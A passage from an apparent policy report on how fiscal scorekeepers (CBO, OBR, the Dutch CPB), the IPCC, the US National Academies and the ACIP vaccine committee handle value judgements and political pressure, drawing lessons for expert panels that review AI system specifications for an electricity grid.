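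Ministers write those targets in a charter, and the House of Commons approves it. The 2011 act forbids the OBR from considering the effects of alternative policies, so it can't publish books of policy options as CBO does. In October 2024 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, changed the measure of debt in one of her targets. The new measure subtracts more of the government's financial assets, including student loans, which gave her more room to borrow for investment. The OBR can calculate debt on both measures, but it has no mandate to decide which target Britain should have. Its judgement is close to a conformance check, with the budget as the system and the charter as the specification.

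The CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, comes closer to comparing value choices. Since 1986 it has costed the manifestos of parties that volunteer them before elections. A party submits detailed measures in confidence, answers the analysts' questions and can revise its plans after seeing provisional results. The CPB then publishes how each manifesto would affect such things as the deficit, employment and household incomes. A voter can see, for example, that one party would accept higher debt to protect benefits while another would cut benefits to limit debt, and the bureau doesn't have to say which is better.

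Critics complain that parties design their policies to suit the CPB's models. If a model predicts that lower benefits will push more people into work, a party that wants a good employment figure has a reason to cut benefits a little further. A reform of schools or child care may show up mainly as a cost, because its gains are hard to quantify or arrive too late. This is Goodhart's law again, and the confidential rounds of revision make it worse, since each round helps a party learn which policies score well. Parties can also decline to submit their manifestos, as Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom did before coming first in the 2023 election.

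American legislators also write laws to suit their scorekeeper's conventions. Brady says Congress frequently extends customs fees into the ninth and tenth years of the budget period to "pay for" spending now. He also cites a rule on Medicare drug rebates that the first Trump administration proposed. Economists expected the rule to raise federal spending, so CBO's baseline included that cost, and any law that delayed the rule appeared to save money. Congress repeatedly delayed the rule, which never took effect, and used the apparent savings to offset other spending.

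The CPB's experience is a reason for reviewers of a grid specification to publish what they can't measure alongside what they can. If a reviewer scored draft specifications in private, the manufacturer could keep adjusting the definition of a blackout until the score improved.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Outsiders can check a scorekeeper's forecasts against results even if they can't follow its models. CBO reports that its June 2024 projections for fiscal year 2025 were 6% too low for revenue and 2% too low for spending, so it overestimated the deficit by 0.7% of GDP. These errors are respectable for a forecast made before the year began, but a single year can't show whether CBO leans one way. The baseline also assumes that laws won't change, so part of any error may come from what politicians did later. A fair test has to separate this from bad forecasting.

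The OBR's best-known mistake was to expect, for years, that growth in productivity (output per hour worked) would recover towards its earlier rate. It didn't, and in November 2025 the OBR cut its medium-term forecast by 0.3 percentage points, to 1% a year. The earlier optimism benefited ministers, because a forecast of faster growth implies more tax revenue. But many forecasters outside government made the same mistake, and there is little reason to think that ministers caused it, so the OBR's independence removed a motive for error but didn't make it better at predicting productivity.

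Comparisons across countries suggest that the forecaster's motive matters. *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) found that governments tended to forecast smaller deficits than they ran. Euro-area governments were especially optimistic when their deficits already exceeded the EU's limit of 3% of GDP. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution provided the forecasts. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern for fiscal councils, which are public bodies that assess or forecast government finances. Countries that had one produced more accurate and less optimistic forecasts.

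Neither study can show how much of the difference the councils caused, because no one assigns councils to countries at random. A government that already intends to publish honest forecasts gives up little by creating one, while a government that relies on optimistic figures has a strong reason to delay. EU law has required euro members to have independent fiscal bodies since 2013, which removes part of this problem, but governments still decided how many analysts to pay for. The institutions also differ too much to be treated as equivalent, since some write the official forecast and others comment on it with a handful of staff. In earlier work for the International Monetary Fund, Debrun and Tidiane Kinda found that having a council made no clear difference by itself. Better results were associated with particular features, such as operational independence and a strong presence in public debate.

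### Whether scores change bills or votes

The influence of budget scores is clearest in how legislators write bills. In 2009 President Barack Obama asked for a health reform that would cost about $900 billion over ten years. The drafters started its main subsidies only in 2014, so the ten-year estimate included several years with little spending. People without insurance had to wait longer, at least partly so that the law would meet the cost target. The score changed the policy, though hardly in a way that supporters of careful analysis would have wanted.

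Evidence about whether estimates change votes is more ambiguous. In March 2017 CBO estimated that a Republican bill to replace that health law would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026, and House leaders withdrew the bill within two weeks. The House passed a revised version in May, before CBO had finished a new estimate, and the Senate narrowly rejected the last attempt. Opponents widely repeated CBO's number. But many legislators had other reasons to worry about a bill that reduced health coverage, and nobody can observe how they would have voted without the estimate.

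The 2025 tax law shows that a large cost estimate does not always stop a bill. Bill Scher argued in the Washington Monthly that Republican leaders needed a credible estimate from CBO because fiscal conservatives in their party might otherwise abandon the bill. He quoted Representative Chip Roy, who called the attempt to count the tax cuts as free "fairy dust". Congress passed the law using a baseline that treated the tax cuts as free, despite a published estimate of $3.4 trillion, and Roy voted for it. Under the pay-as-you-go rule, as CBO (2025) describes it, automatic cuts match the average yearly increase in deficits over five or ten years, whichever is larger. For this law, the cuts would be at least $340 billion a year, far more than Congress has ever allowed the rule to cut.

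Published scores and votes probably understate CBO's influence. Its analysts answer thousands of requests for help each year, many about drafts, and this advice may be confidential. A senator who learns in private that an idea would cost $300 billion may drop it, leaving no bill for a researcher to count. The bills that reach a vote are disproportionately those whose sponsors could accept the score.

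### Charges of bias

White House officials said that economic growth would offset the cost of the 2025 law, and Republicans often complain that CBO underestimates how much tax cuts increase growth. CBO did estimate the effect of growth on the House version. In a letter quoted by Claremont McKenna College, it found that growth would reduce the primary deficit, which excludes interest, by $85 billion over ten years. The conventional estimate was an increase of $2.4 trillion, so growth would offset about 3.5% of it. Critics can still argue that CBO's model understates growth.

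The accusation has also come from the left. In early 2021 CBO published an unfavourable estimate of proposals to raise the minimum wage. Some Democratic Senate staff then pushed for Swagel's dismissal and drew up a list of replacements, according to the Washington Monthly. Swagel had worked for conservative think tanks before joining CBO. Complaints from both parties do not prove that an office is neutral, though they are sometimes cited as proof. The office could be wrong in one direction on taxes and in the other on wages.

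CBO's better answer is to let people check its work. It hires without regard to party, explains the basis of its estimates and publishes reviews of its past errors. Swagel counts 24 collections of CBO data, code and documents on GitHub. The office's *Transparency at CBO* (2026) reports that in 2025 CBO also consulted its panels of economic and health advisers and obtained many external reviews of its work. These practices let even a hostile economist judge CBO's model of the US economy, though a typical voter still could not.

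Among other reforms, Brady recommends confidence intervals for cost estimates and enough published data for outside experts to replicate them. He also backs a bill that would make CBO compare its estimate for a law with what happened after the law passed. These proposals would help people who suspect CBO of bias find out whether they are right. His plan for a statutory panel of health advisers is less reassuring, because 12 of its 15 members would owe their seats to the senior Republicans and Democrats on the budget committees, who have a direct interest in the estimates.

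### Hungary, Britain and the attempt to remove CBO's director

A government can quickly dismantle a budget office it dislikes, as Hungary's did in 2010. Hungary's parliament had created a fiscal council with an expert staff in 2008. Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, and the council soon criticised the new government's budget plans. By the end of the year, the government had cut nearly all of the council's funding and its staff had lost their jobs. A new council replaced it, made up of the governor of the central bank, the head of the state audit office and a chair appointed by the country's president. Under the constitution that took effect in 2012, this council can veto the budget. That gives it much more formal power than CBO, which has no veto, but it lacks the analysts who had made the old council troublesome to the government.

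In Britain, the chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng announced about £45 billion of tax cuts on 23 September 2022 without publishing an OBR forecast, although the OBR had offered to update its figures in time. Investors sold British government bonds, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and five days later the Bank of England began buying bonds. Kwarteng and the prime minister, Liz Truss, both lost their jobs in October. The missing forecast doesn't explain all of this, because the tax cuts were large, interest rates were rising everywhere, and pension funds had to sell bonds to meet demands for cash. But it left investors to guess how the government expected to pay for the cuts, and suggested that the government had no good answer.

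Parliament responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. The Treasury must now ask the OBR for an assessment before announcing measures worth at least 1% of GDP, and if it doesn't ask, the OBR must produce one anyway. Temporary measures in an emergency are exempt. Ministers still make the decision, and can announce the measures even after a damning assessment.

The OBR's next crisis was its own fault. On 26 November 2025, its report on the budget became available online before Reeves began her speech. An inquiry blamed weaknesses in how the OBR published documents on its website, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December. That autumn, an intruder also gained access to some of CBO's emails. Swagel expects to spend more than $7.1 million on cybersecurity in 2026, and partly for this reason CBO planned to shrink from 274 staff to about 268. Security failures can therefore weaken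 an office that holds secret budget plans, even when no politician attacks it.

CBO's director faced a more direct challenge on 15 January 2026, when Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, introduced a resolution to remove him immediately. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) gives no reason. It went to the House Budget Committee, and BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists one sponsor and no later action. The index to the Congressional Record, govinfo's *Congressional Budget Office*, also lists only the resolution's introduction, though it has entries on other CBO matters into March. If the House doesn't adopt the resolution, it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

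### What protected the offices that survived

The strength of a scorekeeper's legal protection doesn't explain whether it survived. A British chancellor needs a parliamentary committee's consent to dismiss the OBR's chair, while a simple majority in either chamber of Congress can dismiss CBO's director at any time. Hungary's first fiscal council had a statute, but it gave little protection once a single party could rewrite both the statute and the constitution.

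CBO has been useful to people who don't trust each other. Democratic leaders didn't act on their staff's push to remove Swagel in 2021. Two years later House Republicans and Senate Democrats recommended him for another term, which CBO's *Organization and Staffing* dates from July 2023. Either party may soon be in opposition and want an estimate that the majority can't dismiss as partisan. A majority can also need a believable number to persuade its own members, as Scher argues about Republican fiscal conservatives. Orbán's party had two-thirds of the seats and less need for an independent scorekeeper. In Britain, bond investors supplied some of the pressure that opposition parties could not.

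A less comforting explanation for CBO's survival is that American politicians can often get what they want without interfering with it. In 2025 the Senate did not need a compliant director because the chairman of its budget committee could choose the baseline. An office that accepts such instructions and publishes the alternative estimate beside the result gives the majority less reason to abolish it. This may be a sensible division of labour between analysts and elected politicians, but it makes CBO's survival weak evidence that a reviewer with the power to reject value choices would also survive.

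Limits on funding or data can also weaken a scorekeeper, though less visibly. Congress sets CBO's funding every year. Government departments must give CBO the information it needs, but the law also restricts access to tax records. In 2024 the Department of Education began taking student borrowers' incomes directly from the tax authority. CBO has no right to see incomes from that source, so it lost data it had used for years. Swagel warned that this would significantly reduce its ability to analyse student aid. The loss may have been unintended, and Congress could restore access by changing one section of the tax code. Until it does, CBO's estimates for one of the government's largest loan programmes will rest on poorer evidence.

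Swagel's term ends on 3 January 2027. WOKV's *The Latest* reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, so the two leaders who choose the next director will probably belong to the same party, unlike in 2023. The president will have no part in that choice, but he does nominate the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee* reports that in November he nominated a senior official from his own budget office. By law, Congress proposes a list of candidates before the president nominates anyone, but this apparently didn't happen.

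## How do scientific assessment panels handle value judgements?

Assessment panels, groups of scientists appointed to summarise evidence for decision makers, mostly have to decide for themselves how much evidence they need before they call a chemical harmless. By contrast, in 2025 a Senate chairman could tell the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) which baseline to use. The best-known panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose rules call for summaries that are "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether any adviser can be fully neutral.

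### How much evidence is enough

The argument from inductive risk starts from the fact that evidence never completely proves a scientific claim. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that a scientist who accepts a claim must therefore decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist who declares a drug free of a lethal dose of poison needs more confidence than an inspector who passes a batch of belt buckles. Rudner concluded that weighing harms is part of the scientist's own work.

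Suppose reviewers must say whether the grid's world model predicts transformer failures well enough to rely on. If the model is sound, relying on it brings a benefit B. If it is unsound, relying on it does harm C. Rejecting it brings neither. When the probability that the model is sound is p, relying on it has the higher expected value if

p > C / (B + C)

The reviewers need to be 80% confident if the harm is four times the benefit, and 99% confident if it is 99 times the benefit. Engineers can raise or lower that confidence by testing the model, but they can't use a test to determine how large the harm is relative to the benefit.

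Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, instead concluded from the same reasoning that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that tests suggest is free of live virus. A doctor who might inject a child needs more confidence in the batch than a vet who might inject a monkey, so a scientist who declares it safe or unsafe can't serve both. The scientist should tell them the probability that the batch is safe and let each decide. Jeffrey admitted that his view had great difficulties. Physics textbooks, for instance, print the laws of electromagnetism without a probability beside them.

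Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either. His argument seems stronger, since a skater can be 80% sure that the ice will hold without accepting a separate claim about how sure she is.

A better answer to Jeffrey is that experts have to choose between risks when they interpret the data, before anyone has calculated a probability to report. Douglas, in *Values in Science*, describes a study in which rats received dioxin, a toxic contaminant, for two years. Toxicologists evaluated slides of the rats' livers for signs of cancer in three rounds over 12 years, and they disagreed about some of the slides. Calling a doubtful slide benign risks missing a carcinogen, while calling it malignant risks a false alarm. Jeffrey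 could reply that the experts should attach a probability to each slide and carry it through the calculation. That might work for one set of slides, but a large model depends on thousands of such choices, and no minister or regulator could make them all.

Philosophers still disagree about the argument from inductive risk. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, maintains that Douglas and others have not refuted Jeffrey, or Isaac Levi, who objected that the argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act. But Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that people who advise governments have to make value judgements for practical reasons, whatever is true of scientists in general. The IPCC's verbal scale illustrates one such reason. "Extremely likely" means a probability above 95%, so an author who puts the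 probability between 93% and 97% has to choose between that phrase and a weaker one, and has reason to consider which error would do more damage.

In her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas argued that when scientists interpret evidence, their values may affect how much evidence they demand but must never count as evidence. For example, a reviewer may ask for more transformer data because a false assurance could kill people, but she may not treat ministers' wish for cheap electricity as a reason to find the data reassuring. Critics object that nobody can tell which of these an expert is doing. Douglas suggests watching how the expert responds to new evidence. Someone who never changes her conclusion either holds extreme values or is treating a preference as evidence, and either is a reason not to rely on her.

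### How the IPCC writes and approves a report

More than a thousand unpaid scientists assess published work for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Governments are involved at the beginning and the end. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), experts first meet to draft an outline, and government delegates then decide whether to commission the report and what it should cover. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees and can add others. The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mixture of newcomers and experienced authors.

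Experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, normally for eight weeks, and then governments and experts review the second. Each chapter usually has two to four review editors, who help ensure that the authors take the comments into account and who cannot oversee material they wrote themselves. Authors must describe competing views that have significant scientific support. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so an outsider can check what a critic said about a paragraph and whether the author answered it well.

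In the final stage, governments accept the chapters as a whole but approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus. Authors check that the summary's wording agrees with the chapters. They can therefore object to a sentence that contradicts the evidence, but they cannot keep a true sentence that a government wants to delete. If the approved summary and a chapter are inconsistent, the authors can change the chapter afterwards.

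### The country groups that governments removed

Working Group III, which covers ways to cut emissions, took its summary to Berlin in April 2014. Delegates from 107 governments spent six days on it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had changed. Governments could not agree on these figures, so the published summary left them out.

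The grouping affected which countries looked responsible, even though the data weren't in doubt. Suppose a rich country emitted 10 billion tonnes a year in 1990 and still does, while a middle-income country has gone from 3 billion to 12 billion. A chart of growth since 1990 would show the entire increase coming from the middle-income country, while a chart of total emissions since 1900 might show most coming from the rich one. Developing countries objected to the graphs because, as The Third Pole reports, they thought these would give an advantage to industrialised countries, which they hold historically responsible for climate change. The income groups also didn't match the 1992 climate treaty, which had listed the industrialised countries separately and given them greater obligations.

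The figures stayed in the full report and its technical summary, which governments did not negotiate. Even so, thirteen delegations recorded reservations about the income groups used there. The IPCC's record of its next session lists these delegations, which include oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar but also India, Bolivia and the Maldives.

Several of the report's authors wrote about the dispute afterwards. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and a coordinating lead author, complained in a post quoted by the climate news site Carbon Brief that governments had insisted on changes "on purely political, as opposed to scientific bases". He also thought many delegates had a conflict of interest because they were negotiators in the talks the report would inform. *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, from the German climate research institute PIK, mentions two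 articles in which other authors analysed the conflict over country groups and the political implications of how scientists present data. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi wrote one, and Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha wrote the other.

Stavins and the governments that objected both have a point. Income is a reasonable way to group countries, but not the only one, and the developing countries were entitled to say so. Deleting the figures was still a poor remedy. A summary that showed the same emissions by income, per person and in total since industrialisation would have given readers more information and shown them why governments were arguing.

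### What the 2010 review could and couldn't fix

The Berlin dispute followed a thorough reform of the IPCC's procedures. In early 2010 critics found errors in its 2007 report, most famously a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Someone had also recently leaked emails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia and elsewhere. The UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, to examine how the panel worked.

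The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) found the IPCC's assessment process successful overall but its management out of date. Governments made the major decisions at an annual meeting. The council recommended an executive committee to act between meetings, with three members from outside the IPCC. It also recommended a senior scientist as executive director. It wanted review editors to use their authority more firmly, because authors who had received 90,000 comments on a tight schedule could easily overlook a good one. It also asked for published criteria for choosing authors.

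The council's criticism of how authors stated uncertainty is directly relevant to Jeffrey's proposal. Some authors expressed "high confidence" in claims with little evidence behind them. Others expressed confidence in statements so vague that they were almost impossible to refute. A reviewer of the grid could make the second mistake by reporting with high confidence that the controller "may affect some vulnerable households". The council recommended that authors give numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and explain where each number came from.

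Governments adopted many of these recommendations. IPCC (2011) records decisions on the selection of participants, the transparency of reviews and the conduct of approval sessions. The IPCC also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a protocol for correcting errors, but it kept line-by-line approval. It set up an executive committee, but filled it with its own officers and left out the three recommended outside members.

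These reforms can catch factual errors, such as a wrong date for a melting glacier, but they help less when both sides accept the numbers and disagree about which to show. Ottmar Edenhofer, the economist who co-chaired Working Group III, said after the Berlin meeting that the IPCC's main challenge was "not one of organization and procedures" but the entanglement of facts and values.

### Mapping the alternatives

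Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, propose that assessment panels act as mapmakers. Panels would set out several policy routes, state the value assumptions behind each, and trace each route's practical consequences, including side effects on other goals such as food security, energy security and poverty reduction. Politicians and the public would then choose between the routes.

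This goes further than Jeffrey's division of labour, in which the doctor and the vet already know what they want. Edenhofer and Kowarsch expect people to revise their goals when they see what achieving them would involve. PIK's *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments* explains that if a route has severe side effects, the panel should critically re-examine both the means and the goal. Someone who favours a strict limit on warming might, after learning how much farmland it would take, accept a looser limit or keep the strict one and decide to eat less meat.

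For the grid, a map might include one route that rotates the cuts, one that caps each household's losses at ten hours, and one that pays for enough reserve capacity to make cuts rare. A minister who had asked only for the lowest total of lost hours might drop that goal after seeing how it would affect the valley.

### Carbon removal and the routes left off the map

An assessment that maps policy options can still favour an outcome by leaving some of them out. According to an abstract for a talk at the AAP Conference (2026), a philosophy meeting in Australia, scientific advisers always help to choose which actions and outcomes are worth considering. Its main case is the IPCC, and scenarios for cutting emissions best support this objection.

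Many of these scenarios rely on taking carbon dioxide out of the air, for example by growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide released. In 2014 Sabine Fuss and colleagues looked at 116 of the IPCC's scenarios that were consistent with keeping warming below 2°C. In 101 of them, at some point after 2050, the world removed more carbon dioxide than it emitted, although no one had shown that such methods would work on close to that scale.

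Part of the reason is that most of the models calculate the cheapest route over the century and discount later costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that it costs $100 to avoid a tonne of emissions today and $300 to remove a tonne in 50 years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the later removal costs about $26 in today's money, so the cheapest route is to remove the tonne later. At 2%, it costs about $111, so the cheapest route is to cut emissions now. Economists disagree about the right rate partly because they disagree about what people today owe to future generations. If emissions cuts are delayed and removal then fails, people who had no say in the rate will live with the extra warming.

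The 116 scenarios weren't a random sample of possible futures. Research groups had chosen what to model, often with similar methods, and the IPCC could assess only what they had published. A politician could easily conclude that carbon removal was unavoidable because 101 of the scenarios used it, but the count alone doesn't show that. It is some evidence that carbon removal is hard to avoid, since many models found no route to the strictest targets when the modellers ruled out bioenergy or carbon storage. But a model may fail to find a route because it allows little change in diet or energy demand. In 2018 the IPCC highlighted a route with much lower energy demand and no carbon capture and storage, which earlier assessments had barely shown.

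The objection shows that the map is not neutral. It is a weaker reason to return to recommendations, because a panel that recommends one route has also chosen which routes to compare, and readers can't see the ones it rejected. The mapping model needs a rule that lets people outside the panel add a route. The IPCC will face more decisions of this kind in its report on carbon removal and storage methods, planned for 2027.

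### The closed method of the US National Academies

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government, do not let sponsors edit their reports. An agency pays for a study and agrees on the questions with them. The Academies then appoint a committee, publish the proposed members' names and invite public comment. The committee gathers evidence largely in public but deliberates in private, and tries to reach a consensus. Outside experts review the draft in confidence. Under a 1997 law, federal agencies may not use advice from a committee that an agency managed or controlled.

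The same law bars anyone with a conflict of interest relevant to the task from serving unless the Academies decide that the conflict is unavoidable and promptly disclose it. The Academies distinguish a conflict, usually a financial interest that could impair someone's judgement, from a strong opinion. They manage opinions by appointing people who disagree. The effect of these rules depends on how strictly the Academies apply them. In 2017 Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported that six of the 20 members of a committee on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts that its report didn't disclose. The Academies rejected the criticism.

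The InterAcademy Council's review of the IPCC, which staff from the Academies' research arm helped to run, shows how the closed method works. Twelve outside experts commented on the draft, and two monitors checked that the committee had considered their comments. The council published the reviewers' names but kept their comments and the draft confidential. Confidentiality lets committee members change their minds without embarrassment and gives lobbyists less information to use. But readers can't tell whether a cautious sentence reflects weak evidence, a high threshold for alarm or a compromise between two members. Members can write a dissent, although few do.

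In the grid example, this method would stop the manufacturer from deleting a table about the valley, but it would not guarantee that the committee would include one to begin with.

### The IPCC without the United States

Consensus among governments has become harder to reach since 2025. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* reports that the Trump administration kept its delegation away from an IPCC session in Hangzhou that February, the first US absence in the panel's history. E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* reports that the administration also stopped funding the panel and nominated no authors for the next assessment. In January 2026, it announced a formal withdrawal from the IPCC and more than 60 other organisations. The IPCC replied that participation is voluntary and remains open to any member country, with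 or without an announcement.

American scientists remained in the process because governments aren't the only ones who can nominate authors. A group of US universities and the American Geophysical Union organised their own nominations. Funding is harder to replace. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that at the March 2026 session in Bangkok, the head of the UN's environment programme warned that the IPCC was spending more than it received.

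The remaining governments can't agree on when to publish. Many want the three main reports ready for 2028, when countries will take stock of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others want more time for governments to review the drafts. A majority backed one workplan in October 2025, but it wasn't adopted because the IPCC requires consensus. That requirement led to the removal of a few figures in 2014, and it can now delay an entire assessment. The Bangkok session also ended without a timetable and postponed a review of the IPCC's principles and procedures.

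### What a panel on AI specifications should borrow

The IPCC's public record of comments and replies would be the most useful thing to copy. If a doctor warned that the grid's world model omitted home ventilators, anyone could see whether the reviewers had answered her. Some details of an AI system, such as those that would help an attacker, will have to stay secret, but a company would rarely need to hide an objection to the definition of a blackout or the weighting of harms. A panel should also accept nominations from several kinds of organisation, so that a government can't keep experts out simply by declining to nominate them.

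Reviews of AI specifications should not adopt line-by-line approval. It makes a summary harder for governments to disown later, but here the people approving the text might be the manufacturers and ministers whose choices the panel was examining, and each could delete embarrassing findings. The Academies' rule is safer because those who commission or face the review can submit comments but can't edit the result. A regulator could still be required to publish a response to each finding by a fixed date, which would commit it to a position without giving it a veto.

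Speed is a problem for both approaches. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years and draws on a large published literature. A company may revise its specification several times in one year, and there may be no outside research on it. Reviewers would have to do more of the analysis themselves, with a small standing staff and access to the AI model. They could also accept requests from outsiders to test a missing alternative, since testing one on a finished AI model would take far less time than building a new climate scenario.

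The panel could also state its findings in a way that respects both Rudner's and Jeffrey's arguments. Suppose its members are 90% confident that the world model predicts transformer failures well enough. By the formula above, relying on the model is justified only if the harm from being wrong would be less than nine times the benefit from being right. The panel could publish the 90%, the doubtful data behind it and the factor of nine. It would still have made judgements in reaching 90%, but the regulator would have to say whether the harm would be more or less than nine times the benefit, and the people in the valley could disagree.

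## What happens when governments replace or overrule expert advisers?

Rules that stop a government from editing a panel's report are of little use if the government can dismiss the panel, as Hungary did with its first fiscal council in 2010. A government can also replace a panel's members with people who share its views, overrule the panel in public, or change what the panel may decide. American governments have done most of these things to their advisers on vaccines and air pollution. The British government changed the remit of the body that decides which medicines are worth their price.

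### The vaccine committee and its replacement

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1964 on who should get which vaccines. The CDC director decides whether to adopt its advice, but Congress has given the committee a role in several laws, which *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026) describes. Insurers must cover any vaccine with an ACIP recommendation in effect, at no cost to the patient. ACIP also draws up the list from which the government buys vaccines for low-income children.

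Some of ACIP's decisions involve value choices. If a vaccine is "routine", doctors should give it by default. Under "shared clinical decision-making", there is no default, and the doctor and patient decide case by case. Most babies whose mothers test negative for hepatitis B would avoid the infection without a dose at birth, but some tests are wrong and some babies catch the virus from other people. Researchers can estimate how many infections a universal birth dose prevents, but whether that number justifies making the dose the default for every family is a value judgment.

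On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee, ACIP. He had called them a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", though they had disclosed their conflicts of interest in detail, according to Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell (2026), in *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*. He named the first replacements two days later. The lawyer Aaron Siri defends the change in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, arguing that the old members promoted vaccines with little regard for safety and that the new committee was at least a move towards balance. Critics of the old committee also say it settled its recommendations in closed meetings before voting in public. The Defender's *CDC Vaccine Advisers Made Decisions Behind Closed Doors* repeats this charge from an interview with a medical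 editor. If the charge is true, it is a good reason to open the meetings but a weak reason to replace every member.

The new committee soon reversed established advice. In June it voted against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September it moved COVID-19 vaccines from routine use to shared decision-making. It also recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). In December it voted 8 to 3 to leave the hepatitis B birth dose to individual decisions when the mother tests negative.

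Kennedy and his officials also made changes without the committee. In May 2025, before the dismissals, he ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. On 5 January 2026 the acting CDC director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 on the advice of the heads of three other health agencies. President Trump had asked for a review, and government lawyers argued that the United States was "a high outlier in the international community" (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*). Other countries' schedules are useful evidence, but copying them also means adopting those countries' judgements about which diseases are worth preventing and at what cost.

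The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for children's doctors, published its own vaccine schedule in August 2025. Kennedy responded by warning doctors that the law did not shield them from liability if they departed from the CDC's list. Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026) cites a poll in which 77% of respondents trusted the AAP, while about 40% were confident that Kennedy provided trustworthy public health information. Parents can use the AAP's schedule as a second opinion, but an AAP recommendation doesn't oblige insurers to pay for a vaccine.

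### What "fairly balanced" means in court

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the executive branch to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and suited to their work. It also requires agencies to guard against inappropriate influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members. The AAP and other medical groups sued under this and other laws. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, found that they would probably win.

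Murphy began with the committee's purpose, advising on vaccines. By his most generous count, only six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with them. Others, including a psychiatrist and a cardiologist, were experts in other fields, and he reasoned that they couldn't balance the views within the relevant expert community because they didn't belong to it. He also considered how Kennedy had chosen the members. Recruitment had historically taken about two years, with an open call for candidates and a review of each one. Kennedy's first round took less than four months, and his department published no official notice inviting nominations.

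The finding about expertise is less secure than the one about procedure. The government gave the court little more than the short biographies on ACIP's website, and Murphy accepted that fuller evidence might show relevant experience. Siri complains that government lawyers could have submitted the members' CVs and didn't. Expertise is also only part of balance, because fifteen vaccine specialists could all have excellent credentials and the same low threshold for recommending a vaccine for routine use.

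The judge suspended 13 appointments, the new committee's votes and O'Neill's schedule. This restored the June 2024 schedule, as Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) explains. He did not suspend the May 2025 order on COVID-19 vaccines, because later changes might have superseded it. These rulings are preliminary until the court makes a full decision. He refused to say who should sit on the committee, because striking a balance was the agency's job.

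He did reject the government's claim that courts could not review the schedule at all. When he asked whether courts could review a CDC policy that encouraged people to catch measles, the government's lawyer said no. Both sides called ACIP advisory, the government to argue that O'Neill could ignore the committee and the medical groups because the balance rule covers only advisory committees. The government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) quotes the medical groups as saying that ACIP's recommendations take effect only when the CDC director adopts them.

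The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. At the hearing on 6 October, the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address", according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Another judge, William Kayatta, asked whether the AAP would still be injured if the suspended members met and adopted exactly the advice it wanted. Its lawyer said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced. *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, by Malone and Malone, reports this exchange. Robert Malone is one of the suspended members, but Kayatta's question is fair. If courts protect only people whom the advice harms, nobody may be able to challenge an unbalanced panel until its advice has harmed someone.

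The court had not ruled by mid-November. Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* says that ACIP has not met since December 2025 and is next due to meet in February 2027. The delay affects a flu vaccine that regulators approved in August for people aged 50 and over, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which summarises a Guardian report. Without a recommendation by the end of 2026, insurers won't have to cover the vaccine until at least January 2029.

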